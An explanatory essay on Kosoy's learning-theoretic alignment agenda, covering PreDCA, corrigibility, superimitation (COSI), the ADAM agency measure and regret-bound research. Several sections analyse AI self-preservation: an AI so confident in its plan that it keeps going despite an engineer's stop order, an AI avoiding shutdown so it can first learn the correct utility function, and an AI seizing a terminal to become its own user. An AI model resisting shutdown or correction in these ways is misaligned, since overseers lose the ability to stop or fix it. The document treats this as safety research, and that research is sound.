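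Suppose the AI is carrying out a plan when the engineer tells it to stop. The plan is worth 1 to her if it suits her goals and −4 if it doesn't, and stopping is worth 0. She would object to 90% of bad plans, and to 20% of good ones because she misunderstands them. If the AI was 90% sure that the plan was good, her objection lowers its confidence to 67%. Continuing then has an expected value of about −0.67, so the AI stops. If it was 99.9% sure, her objection lowers its confidence only to 99.6%. Continuing is then worth about 0.98, so the AI carries on.

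Kosoy herself listed this "inherent incorrigibility" as a weakness of PreDCA. Once the AI is confident that it has correctly detected and classified its precursors, it will defer to the user only as far as the inferred utility function requires.

Delegative agents also stop deferring when they become confident. In the tea and coffee example, the agent eventually makes the same drink forever, and the advisor cannot interrupt it because the advisor acts only when the agent delegates. But a delegative agent must hand over control whenever no action is good enough under all the surviving hypotheses, and Kosoy could prove what this achieves. PreDCA has no such step and no comparable theorem, so an error in the definition of the user could go uncorrected from the start.

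### The dispute over corrigibility

An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down, even when its current goals give it a reason to resist. MIRI proposed in 2014 that researchers look for ways to build such AIs. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* presents corrigibility as a safeguard while an AI is becoming more powerful but is not yet perfectly aligned.

Uncertainty about human values gives an AI a reason to listen to people, but it might not provide this safeguard. The Arbital article *Problem of fully updated deference* explains why. Suppose an AI is equally unsure between two utility functions, and the humans know which one is correct. Optimising the wrong function is worth 0 and the right one 1, so choosing at random is worth 0.5 on average. A compromise is worth 0.3 under either function. If the AI shuts down, the humans will achieve 0.6. Shutting down is the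 best of these options, so the AI appears corrigible. But it can do better by avoiding shutdown, watching the humans until it knows which function is correct, and then optimising that one, which is worth nearly 1.

An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown even while it is still uncertain. The article concludes that it will behave much like an AI that had its final utility function all along. Whether that is bad depends on the final function. If the AI would reliably learn people's true values, its makers could let it improve itself at any speed. According to the article, no formal proposal of this kind had survived scrutiny as of 2017. It described the ideal as a function that takes a purely physical description of the universe and returns what people value. PreDCA attempts something very close to this.

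The dispute is therefore largely about how far to trust the inference. An AI that learns values has an incentive to obey a shutdown instruction if it can learn something from the instruction about which actions are valuable. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents scenarios in which a mistake in the AI's model of possible rewards removes that incentive. Something similar could happen in PreDCA. If a badly chosen threshold led the AI to mistake a visitor in the office for the user, the engineer's order to stop would give it little information about the goals it was pursuing.

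Adding more uncertainty to the AI's prior doesn't solve this, because the AI still uses some formula to infer goals from evidence, and that formula may be wrong. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* argues that the programmers must be able to observe and correct the AI in that case, rather than have it extract everything its formula implies and then ignore the programmers. In PreDCA, the formula consists of the definitions of precursor, user and goal, and Kosoy was not yet confident in her definition of precursor.

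Kosoy's main reply is that corrigibility is a poor target. She doubts the problem is clear enough to solve, and suspects a perfect theory might show it to be a confusion. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she calls corrigibility "not especially natural" and infers that it will be especially hard to formalise and implement. Arbital's article raises the opposite possibility, that corrigibility has a simple central principle which doesn't depend on the details of human values. Kosoy thinks it is more promising for the AI to learn human values in full. An AI can at least look for those values in an existing person, whereas there may be nothing in the world it could study to learn what corrigibility is.

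Kosoy thinks some weak forms of corrigibility may be feasible, such as the Hippocratic principle, and that powerful enough tools for inspecting an AI's reasoning would reduce the danger. With such tools, an engineer could check whom the AI had identified as its user and what it had inferred that person wanted. The engineer would need to do this before the AI was able to resist, because someone who finds a mistake may still be unable to correct it.

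Recent work gives some reason to doubt that corrigibility is so hard to formalise. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, presents a complete formal solution for the off-switch game, a model in which an AI decides whether to let a person turn it off. The agent has five separate utility functions, covering deference, keeping the switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. They are weighted so that no gain in a lower-priority function can make up for a loss in a higher-priority one. Nayebi proves that the agent is exactly corrigible in a single round, even if it observes only part of the situation. In 2025, *Corrigibility Transformation* introduced a way to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible version without sacrificing performance. It uses the agent's predictions of the reward it would receive if it could block changes to its goal without giving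 anything up.

Both results count against Kosoy's prediction about formalisation. They are weaker evidence against her claim that corrigibility is not a natural concept, since Nayebi's solution needs five separate components in a fixed order. Neither result directly provides a corrigible version of PreDCA. The 2025 method uses predictions of reward, while PreDCA's AI receives no reward and has no designated channel for asking it to change its goal.

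## Superimitation: pursuing the user's goals better than the user can

In 2023 Kosoy recast PreDCA as Physicalist Superimitation, which she has since renamed Computational Superimitation (COSI). This simpler protocol drops PreDCA's test for precursors and the sorting that followed, and uses only the simplified form of user detection. Kosoy therefore no longer needs the classifier for malign agents that she had no concrete plan for building.

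Like PreDCA, the protocol doesn't require the user to choose, answer or approve anything. The new name reflects a question that PreDCA didn't emphasize, which is how an AI can learn someone's goals from imperfect behaviour and then pursue them better than the person does.

### Doing better than the original

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* defines superimitation as a relation between two agents, an original and an imitator. The imitator receives the original's policy and pursues the same goals significantly better. The policy covers what the original would do in every situation, including those it never meets.

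Ordinary imitation aims only to act as the person would. Inverse reinforcement learning usually aims for behaviour that is as good as the person's, or better only because it is less noisy. The delegative agent in the tea and coffee example improves on its advisor only by making the preferred drink more consistently. A superimitator would also look for drinks that the person would love but had never thought of making.

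This ambition makes superimitation harder to defend as safe. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six arguments that an advanced algorithm trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction, and explain why they think each one fails. Even if they are right, their conclusion doesn't apply to a superimitator, which deliberately departs from human behaviour. Kosoy counts this freedom as an advantage. The AI in her protocol optimises directly for goals in the world, with no limits on its knowledge, its methods or the size of its impact, and people need not understand its plans. Its safety therefore depends on inferring the right goals.

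That inference poses a puzzle. An agent's behaviour presumably determines its goals exactly only in the limit of perfect agency, but a perfect agent's pursuit of its goals can't be improved. If the agent is imperfect, errors in the inferred goals might cancel out the benefit of pursuing them better.

Suppose a person achieves 80% of the value available to them, and an AI would achieve all of it if it inferred their goal correctly and none of it otherwise. On average, the AI does better than the person only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right. If the person achieves 99%, their goal should be easier to infer, but the AI needs more than a 99% chance of being right and can add at most 1% of the available value.

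### Where the advantage could come from

Kosoy's answer is to give the imitator something the original lacks. The original could then be close to perfect within its own limits, which would make its goals clear, and the imitator could still do better.

The extra resource might be a wider range of actions and observations. In one version, each of the AI's actions and observations corresponds to one of the person's, and the AI uses this correspondence to apply the person's utility function to itself. But if the person values the experience of a good meal, the AI would then pursue that experience for itself, which doesn't benefit the person.

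In another version, the person and the AI act side by side, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, except that the AI knows the person's full policy from the start. The AI sees everything the person sees and does, and maximises the person's utility. If that utility depends on what the person observes, the AI can succeed by surrounding them with pleasant illusions. It is also unclear how to build an AI that can observe a person so completely.

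A utility function over the world, rather than over observations, might solve the problems with the meal and the illusions. Kosoy still finds this kind of advantage disappointing because she wants the AI to be superhuman by thinking better. An AI that only had better cameras and motors might be much less capable than its competitors.

She therefore prefers an advantage in computing power. She models this with metacognitive agents, which can act on the world and also run programs and see their outputs through an internal interface. The imitator might run programs faster than the original, or run some that the original cannot run at all. Kosoy expects the mathematics to focus on a limit in which both agents can run every computation, which they approach at different speeds. The original's goals could then become clear in the limit, while the imitator keeps its computing advantage at every stage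 before it.

The internal interface also brings back PreDCA's problem with outside computers, since a program that the AI runs might be hostile. Kosoy's preferred source of advantage also has the least settled mathematics, because she and her colleagues are still working out the theory of metacognitive agents.

### Measuring agency with ADAM

To infer goals from a policy, Kosoy uses the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM. It gives every policy π a score, which she tentatively defines as

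g(π) = sup over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

where the minimum covers every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected utility as π.

Here U is a computable utility function with values between 0 and 1. M is a universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer. Its programs define a simplicity prior, so M stands for the agent's initial beliefs. K is the length in bits of the shortest description. "Sup" means the highest value, or the limit that the values approach if no U and M reach it.

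Each combination of a possible goal and a possible set of beliefs gives π a value, which is the length in bits of the shortest policy that would do at least as well as π by those standards, minus the number of bits needed to describe the goal and the beliefs. The score of π is the highest of these values. A policy scores well if it is good at something that is easy to describe and no simple policy is equally good at it.

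Suppose the shortest description of a program that plays Go takes 10,000 bits. With the beliefs held fixed, three possible goals might give these figures:

| Possible goal | Shortest policy that does at least as well | Length of the goal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at Go | 8,000 bits | 300 bits | 7,700 |
| Do exactly what this program does | 10,000 bits | About 10,000 bits | About 0 |
| Accept any outcome | About 10 bits | About 10 bits | About 0 |

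The goal "do exactly what this program does" scores about zero because it is as long as the program it describes. The brain-copy goal fails under a simplicity prior for the same reason.

ADAM also rules out the explanation that the program is trying to lose and failing. Passing on every turn is a very short policy that loses at least as often, so "lose at Go" gets a low score. Kosoy disagrees with Mindermann and Armstrong's conclusion that behaviour alone cannot reveal what someone wants, because ADAM attributes to an agent only goals that it is good at achieving. This assumption about agents does not by itself correct for biases that consistently skew a person's choices in one direction.

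Kosoy gives four properties of ADAM that are easy to check:

- AIXI has an infinite score.
- A computable policy's score is at most about the length of its own description. The score can therefore be read as the number of bits in the description that contribute to agency.
- Some computable policies have arbitrarily high scores that are close to this maximum.
- Switching to a different universal Turing machine for measuring lengths changes the score by no more than a constant.

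Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's older measure of intelligence lacks the last property. It scores a policy by its expected utility under a simplicity prior, so the result can depend heavily on the choice of machine. It also takes the utility function as given, whereas ADAM searches for one.

The agency score in infra-Bayesian physicalism is closely related to ADAM. If its random policies come from a simplicity prior, the main difference is that it measures how likely a random policy is to do as well, while ADAM measures the length of the shortest such policy. Kosoy doesn't know whether the two scores always agree up to a constant. She slightly prefers ADAM because she has not been able to show that the agency score comes close to its maximum.

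Kosoy conjectures that if a short program generates policies at random, their average score will be no more than about the length of that program. This would prevent the length-based measure from rewarding mere complexity, which anyone can produce by tossing coins to write a very long policy.

Other researchers measure agency differently. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes MacDermott and colleagues' 2024 definition, under which a decision is goal-directed, relative to a given utility function, to the extent that it can be predicted by assuming that it optimises that function. ADAM instead gives higher scores to performance that is hard to match. It also compares all possible utility functions and penalises the long ones, as an AI needs to do if it has to discover a stranger's goals.

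### Short programs that search everything

One reader noticed that some very capable agents should have low scores, because a program that explicitly searches for the best plan can be short. The program can also specify an astronomical amount of computation in very few bits by using an extremely fast-growing function.

In Go, for example, if a general search procedure takes 2,000 bits and the goal takes 300, a program of about 2,300 bits could play perfectly by examining every possible continuation. It would replace the 8,000-bit policy in the top row of the table, lowering the original program's score from 7,700 to 2,000. The search program itself could not score much above 2,300, even though no opponent could outplay it.

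Kosoy agreed that this was an important point and said it was why she regarded the present version of ADAM as a toy model. A more realistic version would count a policy's computing time as well as its length. The exhaustive searcher's enormous computing time would then count against it, so it would no longer make the Go program look easy to match.

### Does behaviour determine a single goal?

Once ADAM has identified an agent, the candidates for its utility function are those with the highest or nearly the highest score. There's no natural choice for a rock. Kosoy expected the choice to become more definite for stronger agents, so she studied the extreme case of AIXI with a known prior.

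Even AIXI's behaviour cannot reveal everything about its utility function. Doubling every utility or adding 5 to all of them changes no decision, much as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which day is warmer. Small changes to a few rewards may not affect any decision either. Kosoy therefore conjectured that if the same policy is AIXI for two computable utility functions U₁ and U₂, the two are "locally equivalent". This means that for any endless history of actions and observations, there is some number of steps n such that, among all the histories that share its first n steps,

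U₁ = αU₂ + β

for some positive α and some β. Different histories can have different values of α and β.

A reader asked whether the conjecture was too strict, because squaring a utility between 0 and 1 leaves the best outcome unchanged. Kosoy replied that squaring changes expected values. An agent choosing between a certain utility of 0.6 and an even chance of 0 or 1 takes the certain option. After squaring, the certain option is worth 0.36 and the gamble is still worth 0.5, so the agent takes the gamble.

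The reader's other question refuted the conjecture. In Go, changing the value of some bizarre losing position from −1 to −1.01 shouldn't affect the winning strategy, because good play never leads there. Kosoy acknowledged that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false". U₂ can match U₁ everywhere except after some action that the agent never takes, where it is always zero, and the agent's behaviour would be the same. She suggested four possible repairs:

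- Let utility depend only on observations, not on actions.
- Use instrumental reward functions, in which the reward depends only on how the environment would respond to the agent from then on.
- Compare U₁ and U₂ only on histories that the agent's policy could produce.
- Require the policy to be optimal even in situations that it would never lead to.

Kosoy warned that the third might not be enough for superimitation. A superimitator is useful because it brings about outcomes that the original never would. If the original's behaviour determines only the values of outcomes it could reach itself, the inferred goal could assign a new outcome a very high or very low value with equal justification. She did not know how to extend the fourth to imperfect agents.

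Another counterexample is a problem for the first repair. An agent sees either a green light or a red one at each step, and cares only about k, the number of green lights before the first red one. Let U₁ = 1 − 2^(−k) and U₂ = 1 − 3^(−k). Both increase with k, so with a suitable prior the agent should always press the button most likely to keep the light green, whichever utility it has. But the α needed to convert U₂ into U₁ is 1.5^k, which grows without limit with k, so no single value works for all histories close to an endless run of green.

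This policy is so simple that its ADAM score is low, but Kosoy was interested in agents with infinite scores. The commenter who constructed the example suspected that the same problem occurs for those agents, but could not find a case. No version of the conjecture has been proved yet, and even a correct version for ideal agents would not settle how much an imperfect person's behaviour reveals about their goals.

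### The protocol from start to finish

In practice nobody can give the AI a person's policy, so the protocol has to obtain it. Recording someone's behaviour doesn't show what they would have done in other circumstances. The boundary between the person and their environment is also unclear. Their inputs might be the light on their retinas or the signals that reach the cortex, and their inner monologue might or might not count as output. Even if the designer settled this, an AI connected to sensors on the person's muscles might learn to care about the sensors instead of the muscles.

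Kosoy's solution combines the bridge transform, which identifies the programs a hypothetical universe is running, with ADAM, which identifies the agents among those programs. Together they would form an agent detector that takes a hypothesis and returns each agent in it as a complete program rather than a record of behaviour. Kosoy suspects that a version of ADAM for metacognitive agents would treat part of a person's inner life as exchanges through the internal interface, but she does not know how the theory would apply to real brains.

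The full specification is as follows.

1. For each hypothesis in the prior, find all the agents, then identify the user among them. Discard the hypothesis if it has no user or more than one. Otherwise, infer the user's utility function.
2. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior, using in each hypothesis the utility function of that hypothesis's user.
3. Optionally, infer each possible user's prior as well.
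4. Then find a bargain between all the possible users, with the policy from step 2 as the fallback if they cannot agree.

The optional steps allow acausal trade, in which agents who can't communicate each act partly for the other's benefit because each expects the other to reason the same way. Suppose that two hypotheses remain, one in which Ann is the user and one in which Ben is. Step 2 ignores anything Ann wants in Ben's world, even if she cares about it a great deal and granting it would barely hinder Ben's goals. Both might therefore prefer a different policy.

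Kosoy proposes Nash bargaining, which chooses the policy with the largest product of the users' gains over the fallback. Suppose the fallback is worth 0.5 to each of two users, Ann and Ben, by their own values and beliefs. If one alternative is worth 0.9 to Ann and 0.6 to Ben, the product of their gains is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. If another is worth 0.7 to Ann and 0.8 to Ben, the product is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The AI chooses the second, although both alternatives have the same total value, and neither user is worse off than under the fallback.

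This procedure assumes one real user, and Kosoy has left the extension to groups for later. It also specifies what the AI should optimise but gives no practical algorithm for doing so.

### Acting on the user's own beliefs

Kosoy wants to prove that COSI approximately meets her criterion for alignment, which is to maximise the user's expected utility as calculated from the user's own beliefs. A rational user can choose an AI only on this basis. Her argument relies on ADAM for the user's values and on an informal conjecture, the physicalist agreement conjecture, for the user's beliefs. Under this conjecture, two physicalist agents (agents that reason according to infra-Bayesian physicalism) will come to have similar beliefs if they live in the same universe, start with similar priors and share most of their evidence.

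Cartesian agents need not agree in this way, even if their priors are formally identical, because each prior is about that agent's own actions and observations. If Alice and Bob are both cartesian and Alice is far more influential, she takes the possibility of being in a simulation much more seriously than he does. Even if both decided that they were in simulations, each would imagine being the one the simulators were interested in.

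Suppose Alice and Bob are both physicalist agents and Alice observes Bob closely. Anyone who simulates Alice's experiences accurately has to simulate Bob too, because he is part of what she sees. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, running Bob's program is enough for Bob to exist, whatever the reason for running it. Bob therefore expects to be in the simulation made for Alice, and he gives that hypothesis about as much weight as she does.

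In COSI, the AI is Alice and the user is Bob. If the conjecture holds, the AI's power no longer makes it more suspicious than the user that it is in a simulation. The AI can still give a malign simulation hypothesis some weight, but only about as much as the user would on the same evidence. Acting on the hypothesis to that extent is what the user would consider reasonable.

The crude simulations that worried Kosoy in PreDCA could break this argument too. If the simulators deceive Alice without running anything that Bob would recognise as himself, Alice takes the simulation seriously but Bob does not. Kosoy's replies are much the same as for PreDCA.

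The AI and the user also have different priors. Kosoy expects the difference to be like that between measuring simplicity in two programming languages. If translating between the languages takes 20 bits, the AI and the user could initially disagree about the weight of a hypothesis by a factor of about a million. Enough evidence removes the disagreement when every mistake is reversible, but with traps the AI may have to make an irreversible choice before it has that evidence. Kosoy thinks the effect is "perhaps not critically" important, and suggests that the protocol could make more use of the prior it infers for the user. She has no bound on the harm the difference could cause.

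The conjecture also says nothing about a user who isn't a physicalist agent, and it is unclear whether people are. The same question affects values, because ADAM must model the user as one type of agent or the other. Kosoy described three options in 2023:

- **Both are physicalist.** The agreement conjecture could then apply directly. When Kosoy wrote, this option required an explanation of how human values could obey the monotonicity principle, but her later version of the theory seems to remove that requirement.
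- **The user is cartesian, and the AI is "transcartesian".** The AI would reason from the user's special point of view instead of its own. Kosoy had only an early sketch of how to formalise this.
- **The user is cartesian, and the AI is physicalist.** The AI would have to translate the user's utility function into its own terms. Under the monotonicity principle, it would ignore the user's wish that certain computations should not run, though it would have little incentive to run them itself.

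### Do people have utility functions?

A more basic objection is that humans have no utility function for COSI to find. Critics base this on the many departures from rational choice that psychologists and behavioural economists have documented.

Kosoy is unconvinced. She suspects that much of the research would not replicate, but her main argument is that people recognise irrational behaviour as irrational. When they learn about a bias, they try to correct it unless it is too minor to be worth the effort. She therefore sees biases as the result of limited information, limited computing power or noise, and not as a fundamental part of what people want.

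She also argues that the objection undermines itself, because anyone who calls an AI "safe" or "aligned", or asks which design people should choose, is already treating people as having fairly well-defined values. Kosoy compares these values to the sun's centre of mass, which astrophysicists can use in many calculations even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun.

A person might instead contain several competing agents, or have preferences that change over time. Kosoy begins by modeling each person as one agent, and would add complications only once researchers understand this simple model and can see that it fails. She thinks such a person might behave like a single agent anyway, because the competing parts, or the earlier and later selves, would cooperate.

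These replies don't fully answer *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which argues that preferences fail to capture the rich meaning of human values, that some values may be incommensurable (impossible to measure on one scale), and that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility. Suppose someone can't rank a career in medicine against one in music, and a slightly higher salary in medicine doesn't settle the matter. If they valued the two careers exactly equally, the extra money would decide it. A utility function has to put medicine above music, below it or level with it, so it can't represent this attitude. Learning that the attitude is inconsistent with expected utility may not make them want to change it, so Kosoy's test for an error doesn't apply here.

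Her argument about alignment is weaker here too. People need some values to call one outcome better than another, but those values don't have to rank every pair of outcomes. If COSI assigns a complete ranking to someone who doesn't have one, the AI will settle some of their hardest choices for them.

Kosoy allows for alternatives to ordinary expected utility, including Nash bargaining, her own infra-Bayesianism, and quantilisation, in which an agent picks at random from its best options instead of always taking the top one. She points out that each came from work on a concrete problem, and asks critics for either a clearly better theory or a specific problem that expected utility cannot solve. Incommensurable values may be such a problem for COSI, because the protocol needs a number for every outcome before it can choose a policy.

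### Who would decide that COSI is ready?

*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, a more recent essay, classes COSI as an attempt to write down the correct goal for an AI before training it. Its author doubts that anyone can specify a particular human with mathematical precision. If the designer defines the user as whoever has access to a certain terminal, the AI might seize the terminal and become its own user.

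COSI partly defends against this trick. The AI identifies the user from the start of its own history and counts only the goals the user had before the AI could affect them, so it would gain nothing by taking over the terminal later. The broader criticism still applies because the specification depends on exact definitions of "agent" and "user". The essay adds that humans are not perfect examples of any mathematical object of reasonable size, and that very few people understand COSI's assumptions "well enough to question" them. Its author hopes Kosoy and Appel will not decide on their own that they have specified alignment correctly and then build a superintelligence.

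Kosoy and Appel make up the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), the group that works on the learning-theoretic agenda. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a proposal for funding to hire a third researcher, Kosoy describes Physicalist Superimitation as "one candidate approach" to a provable protocol. The group's three main research areas were how learning algorithms exploit structure in the world, metacognitive agents, and interactions between several agents, all of which are possible foundations for a protocol.

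Kosoy, replying to the essay for herself and CORAL, said she hopes they will build a superintelligence based on COSI or a descendant of it, but only after the theory is much more developed. She wants researchers to reduce the theory's assumptions to a simple core, work out their consequences in detail and check them against physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology. She also wants them to build small versions and study these with interpretability tools derived from the theory.

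CORAL would welcome criticism from other researchers and would support a global moratorium on such systems that also applied to CORAL. Without a moratorium, Kosoy would not commit to waiting for an academic consensus that she expects will never come. If other projects were about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause, she would be willing to proceed with less validation than she would otherwise want.

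## What would have to be proved before any of these protocols could be built

COSI specifies what an AI should optimise without giving an algorithm, and the known rates for delegating agents hold only for finite lists of hypotheses that include the true one. To build one of these protocols, researchers would first need a prior that a computer can plan with, a guarantee that holds when no hypothesis is exactly true, and a way to act in a world with traps. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists all three as open problems. Since 2025, Kosoy and Appel have published results on the first two.

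### A prior that a computer can use

No computer can use AIXI's prior. Kosoy wants to prove that there is a family of priors with four properties:

- Hypotheses that are simpler to describe get more weight.
- The hypotheses are rich enough to include sophisticated models of the real world.
- For each hypothesis, a computer can find a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the history and of the hypothesis.
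- If there are no traps, an efficient algorithm can learn which hypothesis is true, with a good bound on regret.

Theorists have efficient algorithms for Markov decision processes with few states and no traps. But 20 objects with 10 possible states each have 10^20 combinations, so a realistic model has far too many states to list, and an algorithm has to exploit the model's structure. Kosoy is therefore looking for a language that can describe complicated worlds as combinations of simple parts but is less powerful than a general programming language, whose programs can run forever. One candidate has just two operations. One combines parts that don't affect each other, and the other arranges processes in a hierarchy of time scales. For any world described this way, a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time, but in 2023 the language still had no regret bounds.

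It is also unclear what a good regret bound would be. A few extra bits in a hypothesis can make it take far longer to learn, just as a slightly longer password can take far longer to guess, so regret can't depend only modestly on the hypothesis's length. Kosoy suggests splitting each hypothesis into a structured part and a part that looks random, as the password would, and expecting the agent to learn only the structured part quickly.

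*Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) studies an easier problem, in which an algorithm predicts the next symbol in a sequence and takes no actions. Kosoy wanted an algorithm that is fast, has a proven limit on its mistakes, and predicts a rich class of sequences almost perfectly. Solomonoff induction, the prediction method behind AIXI, is uncomputable. Deep learning is fast and predicts text extremely well, but theorists have proved few limits on its mistakes.

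One of her algorithms uses LZ77, a standard compression method that divides a sequence into phrases. Each phrase is either a new symbol or the longest stretch that has already appeared earlier. To predict the next symbol, the algorithm finds every earlier place from which the current phrase could have been copied. Each place votes for the symbol that came next there, and the algorithm predicts the winner. A wrong prediction rules out at least half of the places, so each phrase leads to at most 1 + log₂ n mistakes in a sequence of length n. If there are m phrases, then

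number of mistakes ≤ m(1 + log₂ n)

The Fibonacci word, for example, is built from the strings 0 and 01 by repeatedly adding the previous string to the end of the latest one, which gives 010, 01001, 01001010 and so on. Its first million symbols form only 29 phrases, so the algorithm makes at most about 600 mistakes. For a million coin tosses, the bound is more than a million, which any algorithm would satisfy.

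The number of phrases thus serves as a practical substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence. For other substitutes, Kosoy proved that if computing time doesn't matter, a predictor can keep its mistakes roughly proportional to a sequence's complexity if and only if few enough sequences have low complexity by that measure.

Two sequels deal with sequences made by interleaving, as when 000 and 111 give 010101. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, July 2026) measures complexity by the smallest set of rules that determines a sequence. Each rule either fixes one symbol or requires two subsequences, each taken at regular intervals, to match. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, September 2026) restricts the sequences to those built by interleaving in layers, with a fixed set of options for how many strands each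 layer combines. In the table, m is the complexity by each paper's own measure.

| Paper | Structure it exploits | Limit on mistakes | Limit on memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Repeated stretches | Proportional to m log n | Proportional to m log n |
| II | Repeats at regular intervals | Proportional to m log n | No useful limit |
| III | Interleaving in layers | Nearly proportional to m | Nearly proportional to m |

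In the last row, "nearly" means ignoring powers of log n, and for memory the power grows with the number of options for combining strands. Kosoy doesn't know whether one algorithm could handle the wider class in the second paper as efficiently as the algorithm in the third handles its own class.

These are the first pieces of a usable prior, but the algorithms only make predictions from passive observation. An agent also has to predict what would follow from actions it hasn't taken, and then search for a good plan. The mistake bounds also don't yet cover sequences that are partly random.

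### When no hypothesis is exactly true

The real world will probably not match any hypothesis in the prior, no matter how rich the prior is. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* adds that no agent can consider every environment equally likely.

One established approach compares the agent with the hypothesis closest to the truth. Its regret bounds include a term proportional to the distance between that hypothesis and the truth, so the average loss doesn't vanish however long the agent learns. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that the hypothesis usually has to be approximately right in every state, whereas realistic approximations tend to hold only in particular regions. They instead use hypotheses that are true but incomplete, as in infra-Bayesianism. For example, a household robot's hypothesis might give good probabilities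 for how its arm moves but only a set of possibilities for what people will do.

In their setting, the agent chooses an action in each of T rounds, sees the outcome and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Each hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions for each action. In every round, nature can choose any distribution from the set, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. Regret is then

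T × (the best average reward per round that the hypothesis guarantees) − (the agent's expected total reward)

in the worst environment that fits the hypothesis.

Suppose a delivery robot has two true hypotheses. One guarantees an average reward of at least 0.6 on the main road, and the other guarantees at least 0.7 on the back road. If the robot's regret is low for both, it earns an average of at least about 0.7. If the back road would earn it 0.9 but no hypothesis accounts for the extra reward, the theorem still guarantees only about 0.7.

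Appel and Kosoy's main result gives conditions for an agent to learn in this sense, meaning that its regret grows no faster than T^p for some p below 1. The conditions depend on the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, which is roughly how much the agent could still be losing under hypotheses that its actions barely distinguish from its current estimate of the world. A parameter ε sets how small a difference counts as "barely". If the possible loss shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε, and the agent can estimate outcomes well enough, it can learn. If the loss shrinks more slowly than every such power, no algorithm can learn in this sense.

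To estimate outcomes, the agent runs an imaginary prediction market in which every hypothesis is a bettor. It sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If the odds kept contradicting a true hypothesis, that bettor would keep profiting until it owned more than all the money in the market. This is impossible, so large errors can't continue. An additional, pessimistic bettor profits whenever the odds predict more reward than the agent receives, which prevents the estimates from staying too optimistic.

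The theory improves the best known regret bound for robust Markov decision processes that restart after each episode. Over T episodes, the bound grows as T^(1/2) instead of T^(2/3). For a million episodes, these factors are 1,000 and 10,000. However, the new bound grows faster with the number of states S. If both bounds use the same reward scale, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new one is lower only when T exceeds S^7 times the number of actions, which is 20 million episodes for 10 states and 2 actions. The algorithm is also computationally inefficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve the same growth in T.

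In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) asks how well an algorithm can learn incomplete hypotheses when it only has to make predictions. Suppose it is learning the syntax of Python files. If a file begins with "2=", the next symbol has to be another "=", but many symbols can follow "2==". The algorithm predicts a set of symbols, and the prediction is correct if the set contains the symbol that comes next and no symbol that the true hypothesis forbids.

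Predicting every symbol would always include the right one, but it would usually count as a mistake. The algorithm gets no direct sign that it has included a forbidden symbol, because forbidden symbols never appear. Kosoy proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, the lowest achievable number of mistakes in N predictions is constant, proportional to √N or proportional to N, depending on the class of hypotheses. With a million predictions, the √N case means on the order of a thousand mistakes. Ordinary online learning, where each hypothesis gives a single answer, has no such case. The result requires the class to include a true hypothesis, though that hypothesis can leave much unspecified.

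*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working agent of this type. It handles only problems where the agent's decisions don't change the situation it faces next. A hypothesis may contain infinitely many distributions, but the program stores only the corners of the set, because the worst case always occurs at one of them. In a test where the agent had no basis for assigning some of the probabilities, its worst-case regret was lower than that of classical agents.

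They also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains $1 million only if a highly accurate predictor expected the agent to take only the closed box. The infra-Bayesian agent took only the closed box and did better than agents using classical decision theories. These results show that the mathematics can be implemented as a program. They are weaker evidence that the agent would be useful in larger problems, because it is designed to do well in the worst case.

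### Acting in a world with traps

None of this recent work deals with traps. The string-prediction algorithms take no actions, and the agent built by Aryal and colleagues can't change its situation. In Appel and Kosoy's setting, a bad choice in one round never lowers what a hypothesis guarantees in the next.

Traps make planning intractable and leave theorists unsure what to prove, since regret can't always vanish. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists three research directions for these difficulties: metacognitive agents, approximate planning and expanding a known set of safe actions. Delegation is not on the list, although Kosoy had used it four years earlier to prove a regret bound in the presence of traps.

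A metacognitive agent can experiment by running programs, which is usually reversible, unlike walking off a cliff. If the agent survives long enough, it can learn most of the facts about computations that it needs for planning. Kosoy hopes to prove that its behaviour in the outside world then approaches the Bayes-optimal policy.

Existing methods for learning automata (simple machines with finitely many states) might help. They rely on answers to two kinds of question: what the unknown machine does with a given input, and where the learner's current guess about the machine is wrong. The number of questions grows only polynomially with the size of the machine. An agent could answer the first kind by running a program, and the second by making predictions from its guess until one fails.

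This would make planning easier, but it wouldn't supply missing facts about the world. In the world with two buttons, the agent would still need an advisor who knows which one is fatal, however much it computed.

**Approximate planning.** Finding the best plan is NP-hard, but efficient algorithms can come within a known factor of the best solution to many NP-hard problems. A similar theorem for planning would establish how close an efficient planner can get to the Bayes-optimal policy, measured against a fixed baseline. Kosoy notes that planning with traps might be even harder than the NP-hardness result shows, which would make a good approximation less likely. Like metacognition, this approach addresses the difficulty of computing a plan but leaves the agent dependent on its prior.

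**Expanding the safety envelope.** The agent starts with at least one action that it knows to be safe in every state it can reach by such actions. Exploring these actions may reveal other safe ones, which may reveal more in turn. The theorem would compare the agent's long-run performance with that of the best policy that uses only actions the agent can discover to be safe in this way.

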